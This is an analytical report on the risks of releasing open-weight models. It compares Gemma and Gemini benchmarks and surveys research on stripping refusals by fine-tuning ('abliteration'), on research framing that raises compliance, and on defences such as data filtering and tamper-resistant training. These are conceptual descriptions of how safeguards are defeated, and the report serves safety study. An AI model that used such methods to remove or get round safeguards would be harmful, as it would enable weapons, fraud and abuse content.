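| Expert-written science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 64.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 10.0 | 44.3 |

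Gemma was close to Gemini in mathematics but correctly answered fewer than a quarter as many factual questions. A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts, and distillation doesn't change that. The smaller Gemma 3 models fit this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter version still scored 75.6 on MATH but only 4.0 on SimpleQA.

This offers some reassurance to supporters of release. Someone who wants obscure technical facts for a harmful purpose will get many wrong answers from a small model, and may not be able to tell which are wrong. The reassurance is limited because a user can supply the facts. Gemma was only eight points behind Gemini when it was given the relevant document. Gemma 4 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rises from 19.5 to 26.5 when it can search for information. The weakness therefore protects best against people who need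 knowledge they can't find elsewhere.

### Progress at a fixed size

Gemma 4's smallest model, E2B, came out about a year after Gemma 3 27B. Google says in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that E2B roughly matches the older model with a tenth of the parameters. The table also includes Gemma 4 31B, the closest in size to the older model. The memory figures cover only the compressed weights.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
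|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics exam (AIME 2026) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| Memory, compressed | 14.1 GB | 0.8 GB | 19.2 GB |

In March 2025 this level of performance required a good graphics card, but by April 2026 a phone could run a model that matched it overall, with better mathematics and somewhat weaker general knowledge. The tie on GPQA Diamond is less impressive than it looks, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would score 25%.

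"A tenth of the parameters" also understates E2B's size. It counts only the model's 2.3 billion effective parameters, but E2B has 5 billion in all, nearly a fifth as many as Gemma 3 27B. Google lists the uncompressed model at 4.6 GB, which is 2.3 billion weights at two bytes each, so the memory figures evidently leave out the lookup tables that hold about half of the model.

Only Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so part of the improvement comes from extra computation on each question. Google also reports some tests on long documents with thinking switched off. In these, E2B did far better than Gemma 3 27B at finding the right texts in a large collection (50.5 against 8.6), but far worse at tracing connections through a long list (4.1 against 32.8). Thinking makes replies slower, which would annoy someone chatting on a phone but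 matter less to an attacker who can leave the machine running overnight.

Even with these reservations, the change is large. Gemma's score on GPQA Diamond doubled in thirteen months at nearly the same model size. Gemma 4 31B, an open model for home computers, also beat the scores of Gemini 2.0 Pro, Google's large closed model from fourteen months earlier, which were 64.7 on GPQA Diamond and 79.1 on MMLU-Pro. Google published no SimpleQA score for Gemma 4 in the technical report, so it is unclear how much the new model has narrowed the widest gap in the earlier comparison.

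An independent test supports the science result. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 85.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the 31B model and 85.8 per cent for Qwen3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba.

Opponents of routine release say that models of any given size become more capable every year, and Gemma's scores support that claim. But Alibaba reached the same score with a slightly smaller model and without Google's research, so Gemini's contribution did not put Gemma beyond what others could publish. On this benchmark at least, withholding Gemma 4 would have denied very little capability to anyone with a suitable graphics card.

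### What Arena scores can and cannot measure

Google's favourite evidence that Gemma rivals much larger models comes from Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

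$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, had a rating of 1451. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had a rating of 1508. With a 57-point lead, Claude should win about 58 per cent of comparisons between the two, or between 56 and 60 per cent given the margins of error.

For supporters of release, this is good evidence of the benefits, because people who use a model to write letters or explain things would often be just as happy with Gemma. But it is poor evidence of how close Gemma is to the frontier on difficult work. In Google's own figures, two Gemma 4 models are far apart on hard tests, yet the 26-billion-parameter model's rating of 1438 is only 13 points below the 31B's, so voters should prefer the larger model just 52 per cent of the time.

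| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 1451 | 1438 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 8.7 |
| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 36.0 | 14.0 |

If a model with a 13-point Arena lead can score more than twice as high on other tests, a 57-point lead could accompany a very large difference in test scores. Small Arena leads also accompanied large differences a year earlier. Gemini 2.0 Pro was 42 points above Gemma 3 27B on Arena, which corresponds to 56 per cent of the votes between the two, but it answered more than four times as many SimpleQA questions. Gemma 3 had a higher Arena rating than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship at the time, but later scored only 4 per cent on Terminal Bench Hard.

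Voters judge answers to their own requests, mostly by reading them. Many requests are easy enough for either model, and a voter may prefer the clearer or friendlier answer without checking whether it is right. A difficult attack, however, requires a long series of steps that all have to work. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, a voter comparing single steps would hardly notice the difference. Over 20 steps, the first model succeeds 82 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent.

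Neither side should therefore rely on Arena ratings when arguing about danger. Gemma could rate highly without being able to help with a serious attack, and could score close to a frontier model while lacking many of that model's dangerous abilities.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

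Epoch calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It identified the best open model available that day, found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It considered an open model to have caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

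That rule favors open models when scores are uncertain. If Epoch AI instead required a higher score on its best estimate, the lag would be six months. As a cross-check, 8 points take about seven months at the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch found to be 14 points a year.

Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the index can measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a looser estimate of less than one year.

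The lag also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly, and six to seven months for hacking.

Both sides can cite a lag of this length to support their case. Opponents of release can say that a dangerous closed model will have an open equivalent within months, and supporters can reply that one laboratory's restraint therefore delays this very little.

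But these figures describe the best open models of any size. One of the strongest in Epoch's comparison, Kimi K2.6, has a trillion parameters and scored 151.6. Gemma 4 31B had no score on the index, which is Epoch's broadest measure, so the index can't show how far behind the model is.

The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. OpenAI's o1 had passed 140.8 in December 2024, so gpt-oss-120b was nearly eight months behind the frontier at release. It also scores six points below o4-mini, the closed model that OpenAI said it nearly matched, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI therefore openly released a model well below its best, which supports the argument that a laboratory can publish something useful and still hold back its most advanced abilities.

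### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

For Gemma-style models, the more relevant lag is between the frontier and what a person can run on their own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier had been six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

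Epoch's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no newer estimate for home computers. Gemma 4's hardware needs have stayed modest, which is at least consistent with the older estimate. The compressed 31B model takes 19.2 GB, and Google puts the extra memory for a text of about 32,000 tokens at 1.1 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

A lag of a year would give defenders more time than the four-month lag for large open models. It would also mean that a small model is rarely the first open model with a given ability, which supports the argument that each small release has a low marginal risk. Opponents can answer that monitoring ends once people can run a model with that ability on a home computer.

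The lag can also give developers a warning. A developer that tests its frontier model today learns roughly what small open models may be able to do in a year or so, if the trend continues. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* explains that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about weaker ones, so Google already gives models like Gemma 3 a streamlined set of tests and reserves the deeper ones for models that might pose a heightened risk.

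Google can use Gemini's test results to clear a smaller Gemma model only as long as Gemini itself is safe to publish. If Gemini reached one of Google's critical capability levels, Google would have to test the next Gemma directly to find out how much of the dangerous ability it had acquired.

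## Whether safeguards survive once the weights can be changed

The dangerous ability Gemma gains from Gemini would matter less if people could rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Google found few policy violations when it tested Gemma 4, but it tested its own version, and anyone with the weights can train them further. When OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models as a test, their refusals fell almost to zero.

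### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in the weights, and that such knowledge is hard to remove once learned. The developer also has a reason to keep much of it, because a model that can explain a toxin to a medical student is useful.

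Suppose that after refusal training, a model refuses a certain harmful chemistry request 98 per cent of the time and answers it 2 per cent of the time. The training has made the answer less likely, but the model can still produce it. Further training can make the answer likely again without teaching the model any chemistry.

The developer is also at a disadvantage because its safeguard has to withstand every change anyone might make, while an attacker needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. In their view, a developer can at best make this too burdensome for most people. Filters that run alongside the model don't do even that, because a user can leave them out.

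People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained several models on conversations in which every reply was safe and many were refusals. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of their questions about biological weapons before this training and with 86 per cent afterwards. A hospital or ministry that adapts an open model for its own work could therefore unknowingly publish a much less guarded version unless it repeats the safety tests.

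### The study of 21 models

The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The team altered 21 open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 family, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the French company Mistral, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added special defences.

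The team tampered with each model in nine ways, two imitating a well-meaning developer and seven imitating an attacker. An automated grader then scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

A model that scores high for harmfulness is of little use to an attacker if altering it has ruined its general abilities. When no limit was set on this damage, the version of Qwen3 8B that appeared most harmful scored 18 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 59 per cent before alteration. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their original score on that test.

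All 21 models failed. For each one, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models had weak safeguards before any tampering. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant, for example, already scored 0.64. Tampering that imitated well-meaning developers also raised the scores, but much less than deliberate attacks did.

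The best of the special defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but it had a serious drawback.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering | General ability before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| With TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

Part of the drop in ability came from answers in the wrong format. When the team used a less strict grader, TAR's score rose to 24 per cent, still far below the original. Few developers would publish a model that had lost half its ability for a modest gain in safety.

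The team also applied seven published defences to three models. Most made almost no difference to the results of deliberate attacks. Some did well against a much weaker attack once the team had tuned them, and one cut Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But none of the tuned defences brought a model's score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

Such defences may therefore help against accidents and half-hearted attempts. They help much less against the spread of altered models, because once one skilled person succeeds, everyone else can download the result.

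The grader judged whether replies were convincing, not whether they were correct, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 per cent of them would have worked. The limit on lost ability is an indirect check, since it shows only that the model's general ability stayed about the same. The study also covered few large models. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3 32B reached 0.88, which gives no sign that larger models resist better.

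Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the senior researchers, calls the results "sobering" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. She still considers published weights essential to research and accountability, and doesn't conclude that laboratories should stop publishing them.

### Evidence on Gemma

None of the 21 models was a Gemma. The evidence on Gemma is more scattered, but it points the same way.

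*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence and reports tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and several Qwen models. It reports that harmful retraining severely weakened the models' safety, with refusal rates below 30 per cent in one set of tests. The proposed defence held up much better, but Hossain and colleagues' results are a reason to withhold judgement until other researchers have attacked it.

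In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, tested an altered version of Gemma 3. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the model responded to a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The creator of a free program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that he had used it on Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release. That is his own claim, but the Financial Times altered a much larger Meta model in under ten minutes.

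Google replied that this was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*. Both statements can be true, since Google's published evaluations of Gemma 4 cover the unaltered model.

Stronger safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a separate test of six models, Alice found that the originals consistently refused dangerous requests, while the altered versions answered 96 to 100 per cent of them. One of the six, Nvidia's Nemotron, refused every request before it was altered and none afterwards. Alice has a commercial interest in such findings, but its results are consistent with the university study.

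Newer models are not reliably harder to alter either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models with their predecessors. "Abliteration" is slang for removing a model's refusals. Gemma 4 kept somewhat more of its refusals than the previous Gemma after one kind of alteration, but fewer after another.

Removing a model's safeguards might still make it worse in other ways. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an altered 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original. The general knowledge score fell only from 84.4 to 83.8 per cent, which may be noise. Scores on a test of how well a model avoids repeating common falsehoods fell by six to seven points.

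Altering a model can also change it in ways nobody intended. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave intact and altered versions of Gemma and Qwen the same financial evidence and asked them to bet on the market. The altered versions bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often, though no version predicted the market better than a coin flip. The alteration made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. These side effects should worry someone who wants reliable advice from an altered model, but they are too small to make the model useless.

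### A pilot on requests about terrorism

These studies mix many kinds of harmful request, but Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot that focused on terrorism and violent extremism. The London-based non-profit put almost 2,500 prompts on these subjects to 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed. Two of the open models were versions whose safeguards other people had already removed.

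Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 per cent opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

The overall refusal rate includes the two stripped models, so it slightly understates how often the others refused. If every model received the same number of prompts, the 25 intact ones fully refused about 61 per cent of the time. Many intact models were therefore poorly guarded, and two from Mistral ranked at the bottom with the stripped models. Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

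The intact models' refusals also depended heavily on how the user explained the request. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content. Models also refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining guns, which suggests that developers trained hardest on the requests they expected.

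Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum because the testers asked each question only once, even after a refusal. They asked only in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Repeated attempts would presumably have led the intact models to answer more questions, but testing the other kinds of misuse could have raised or lowered the figures.

The pilot is better evidence about intact models than about altered ones. With roughly 90 prompts per model, the difference between 89 and 100 per cent is about ten responses, and two altered models are a small sample. The announcement also doesn't give separate scores for the originals of those two models, so it's unclear how many refusals the alteration removed. Still, both results match what Alice and the university researchers found with other models and questions. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments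 to track versions with their safeguards removed and developers to test for terrorist misuse before release, but it doesn't want open models banned.

### The safety gap

A compliance rate doesn't measure danger by itself, because a model can agree to help and then give a useless answer. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two. They define a model's effective dangerous capability, *D*, as

$$D = a \times c$$

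where *a* is the share of test questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly and *c* is the share of dangerous requests with which it complies. The safety gap is the rise in *D* when someone removes the safeguards.

Two hypothetical models both comply with 5 per cent of dangerous requests at first and 95 per cent after their weights are changed, but one contains twice as much knowledge as the other.

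| | Accuracy | *D* with safeguards | *D* without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable model | 60% | 3% | 57% | 54 points |
| Less knowledgeable model | 30% | 1.5% | 28.5% | 27 points |

The models differ by 28.5 points without their safeguards but by only 1.5 points with them, so a developer who saw only the smaller gap might think them about equally safe. Testing an open-weight model only in its original state therefore misses the difference that matters most after release.

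Dombrowski and colleagues measured this for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The table gives some of their biology results after harmful fine-tuning. *D* and the gap follow from their accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Compliance, before / after | *D*, before / after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
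| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 1% / 33% | 32 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0% / 53% | 53 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 15% / 64% | 49 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 3% / 68% | 65 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% / 67% | 75% / 79% | 50% / 53% | 3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% / 82% | 20% / 95% | 16% / 78% | 62 points |

Accuracy hardly changes in any row, which is direct evidence that refusal training does not remove a model's knowledge. The gap mostly grows with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is an exception because the original already complied with 18 per cent of requests, so removing its safeguards made less difference.

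This supports the case for small releases, but less strongly than the headline finding suggests. Llama 3.1 8B has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the largest Llama, yet its *D* without safeguards is 53 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the largest. The models compared are also from roughly the same generation. Small models have become much more knowledgeable since 2024, and a newer one that matched an old large model's knowledge would have a similar gap once someone removed its refusals.

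A narrow gap doesn't mean a model is safe, either. The smallest Qwen in the table has a gap of 3 points because the original model complied with three-quarters of dangerous requests, so it had little protection to remove. *D* without safeguards is more informative than the gap for deciding whether to release weights, because it measures what an attacker can obtain.

The measure probably exaggerates the danger of small models. Each knowledge question offers four answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25 per cent right by guessing. If it also complied with every request, its *D* would be 25 per cent even though it would be useless. The less knowledgeable of the two invented models, with 30 per cent accuracy, would be barely better than guessing.

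Multiplying the two numbers has another problem. The knowledge questions are harmless ones on related subjects, because publishing real weapons questions with answers would be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that *D* will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Choosing the right answer from four is also much easier than guiding someone through a long project. Fine-tuning to remove the safeguards also made Llama's replies to ordinary trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 points, although another method had almost no such effect.

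### Two replies from supporters of release

The first reply is that a compliant model is only as dangerous as the knowledge it contains. This is consistent with the formula, in which *D* is low whenever *a* is low. Knowledge also matters in practice. Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. A Gemma model that agreed to every request but got the hard parts of a weapon wrong would give an extremist little help.

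The reply is good for harms that need rare expertise but weak for harms that need almost none. Any competent language model can write a threatening letter, a fake bank email or abuse stories like those the altered Gemma 3 produced. For these harms, trained refusal is almost the only safeguard inside the model, so removing it matters even when the model is small.

The other reply, that people can mislead closed models too, is correct, and doing so often takes little effort. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight of ten chatbots helped users who posed as teenagers planning attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Security researchers at F5 Labs (2026) give higher scores to models that resist attacks better. In July 2026, they gave the closed models Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 scores of 93 and 16, and the open GLM-5.2 a score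 of 47.

An intact open model can therefore be better guarded than a closed one, and a laboratory can't claim that its model is safe simply because it keeps the weights private. But the evidence for this compares models as their developers supply them. Misleading an intact model also works less reliably than altering one. In the terrorism pilot, the research excuse brought compliance to 42 per cent, while the stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests without one.

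The developer of a closed model can also correct it after release. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Google cannot correct a copy of Gemma whose safeguards have been removed.

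## Whether safety can be built in before release

A lasting safeguard has to be in the weights when Google publishes them. Researchers have tried two ways to do this. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the training text, so the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to recover. In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains the model as usual, then trains it further so that later attempts to change the weights either fail or damage the model.

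### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered in two stages to remove hazardous biology. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

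1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the documents that the program had flagged and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. The team discarded those above a set threshold.

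Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main training data and 9.4 per cent from a final phase of higher-quality text. With the classifier, the filter removed only 5 per cent of documents from the final phase, so the classifier had judged nearly half of the flagged documents there to be harmless.

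To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model can get 46 per cent of them right by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that models could guess and added a harder test in which the model judges each answer separately. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not drop noticeably.

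The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models withstood this, tolerating more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after the initial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. A hospital that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore much less likely to make it dangerous by accident than one that adapts a model protected only by refusal training.

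An attack of 10,000 training steps is small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which might cost about a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

The researchers think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The documents they used in their attack come from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its test questions, and those documents are fairly harmless. Text that taught someone to make a weapon would take rarer expertise to write. A lack of data could plausibly hold back a lone extremist, but is much less likely to stop a government with a weapons programme. Nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

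The experiment also used weak models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on the public questions, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer, so there was little hazardous knowledge to keep out. None of the models had the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team ran all the attacks itself, and says other kinds of tampering would probably work better.

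### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

A defence called circuit breaking worked better here. The developer trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal calculations while ordinary text leaves them unchanged, so the model struggles to answer even when the answer is in the prompt. But fine-tuning, even on harmless text, quickly removes circuit breaking, so the team tried combining it with filtering.

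| Defence | Hostile fine-tuning | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

An attacker can fine-tune the model to remove the circuit breaking and then give it the papers, so the combination makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't prevent it.

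How much this matters depends on where the attacker gets the papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can connect a model to a search engine can also use the search engine directly, so the model adds less. But a novice may not know what to search for or which of two conflicting papers to believe, and a knowledgeable model could help with both. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that human experts search better than non-experts and that models with more knowledge of a subject may also search better. They know of no direct test on large models. If knowledge does help models search, filtering would reduce the help an attacker gets even when the model can search the web.

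### OpenAI's result with gpt-oss

OpenAI tried milder data filtering on a much larger model, gpt-oss, and got a less encouraging result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company cut several biology data sets by about half and reused filters from GPT-4o.

They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide either model's knowledge. The two score about equally on general tests of science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the cut had worked. But its biology scores were no lower than its general ability would predict.

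Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss further on biology, since removing half the material did no visible harm and restoring it should therefore help little. This is only partly reassuring, because it also suggests that gpt-oss had already learned most of what it could have learned from the missing half.

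The comparison lacks a proper control because OpenAI did not train a second gpt-oss on the full biology data, and o4-mini presumably differs from gpt-oss in other ways that could hide a small effect. The cut to the biology data is also the only data difference that Wallace and colleagues name, so the result is little evidence about the GPT-4o filters. O'Brien and colleagues used a better design, training the same kind of model on filtered and unfiltered text, but with models that few people would choose for serious work.

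### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is thoroughness. OpenAI reduced certain data sets, while O'Brien and colleagues searched every document and preferred to remove too much. Useful facts usually appear in many places, so a partial cut leaves most of them available. Suppose ten documents explain a particular fact and the filter misses each one with probability $m$. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one document gets through is

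$$1 - (1 - m)^{10}$$

| Share of documents the filter misses | Chance that the fact remains in the data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% |

Halving the data would therefore leave nearly every such fact in the training text. The real figures would differ, because a model usually needs to see a fact more than once to learn it, and a filter that misses one document tends to miss similar ones. But the calculation shows why removing half the biology data could remove less than half of a model's biology knowledge.

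Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which often learn a fact from fewer examples. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the filtered models, which have 6.9 billion. Material that slipped through the filter without doing harm at the smaller size might be enough for the larger model to learn from. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such large models need more extensive filtering.

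OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to reason. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly test whether a model remembers a fact, whereas OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A model that understands ordinary biology and reasons step by step can sometimes find such a mistake without having read about it. Filtering training data may therefore become less effective as small models get better at reasoning, and Gemma 4 already has a thinking mode.

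Thoroughness probably explains more than the other two, because a 50 per cent cut would be weak at any scale. But the published evidence is not enough to separate the three explanations. Casper and colleagues add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes such comparisons difficult.

### Newer work on separating dangerous ability

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens, instead of whole documents, to limit what a model learns about medicine. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it reports that training on filtered data takes about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine as training on unfiltered data.

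The study also found that the slowdown grew with model size, the opposite of what one might fear from gpt-oss. But the study only tested models up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is smaller than Gemma's smallest model, and it would be risky to extend the trend to a reasoning model almost twenty times larger. The slowdown also measures how hard the knowledge is to learn from filtered text, not how quickly an attacker could later teach it to the model with unfiltered text.

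Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Inkling, hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence by selecting the training data or changing the model after training. It limits the idea to dangers that depend on specialised knowledge and cites *Deep Ignorance* as early evidence. It calls the approach "an active research question rather than an established solution" and gives two reasons it might fail. A capable model might work out for itself what the developer removed, and dangerous technical knowledge may not be clearly separable from ordinary technical knowledge.

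Anthropic has also worked on this problem, with the company AE Studio, through a method called modular training. AE Studio (2026) announced that Amodei had cited their joint research as promising in his July statement on open weights. Modular approaches generally try to confine certain knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. Unlike filtering, this could let a laboratory train once and keep the full version for itself. AE Studio says the work could lead to models that are both open and safe, but a press release is weak evidence, and the method needs the same adversarial tests that earlier defences went through.

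### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training starts with a finished model that may already know hazardous things. In the most direct version, the developer rehearses the attack.

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for harm, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how well the altered copy performs harmful tasks.
3. A training program adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks.
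4. The process repeats many times with further simulated attacks.

In simplified notation, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{harmful}}(A(\theta))$$

Here $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and each $L$ measures the model's error on one kind of task. The developer wants a low error on useful tasks before the attack and a high error on harmful tasks after it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness to risk for resistance. In a related design, the developer tries to make tampering spoil the whole model, leaving an attacker with a compliant but useless model.

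The weak point is $A$, because an attacker can choose an attack the developer did not rehearse, with different data, a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or a different method of changing the weights. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods train against only a narrow class of attacks. Rehearsing attacks also takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, one of the best-known methods, out of their comparison because it needed so much compute and was delicate to run. TAR was also the defence that greatly reduced general ability in the study of 21 models.

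Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. In tests by other people, the best defences have lasted several hundred steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know. One step can use many examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues treat the gap as real. They add that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

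This record also calls for caution about filtering, because the 10,000-step result comes from the people who built the models. Their claim has a better basis than most, since teaching a model something it never knew is harder than unlocking knowledge it still has. They have also published the models, so other researchers can try to defeat the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the false versions into the training data. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess the answers.

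### What the 2026 review counts as unsolved

In a March 2026 review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems that fall into five groups.

- Training data. Researchers don't know which kinds of harm filtering can prevent, how to filter well across many languages and in images, or when a model can develop a dangerous ability from harmless text.
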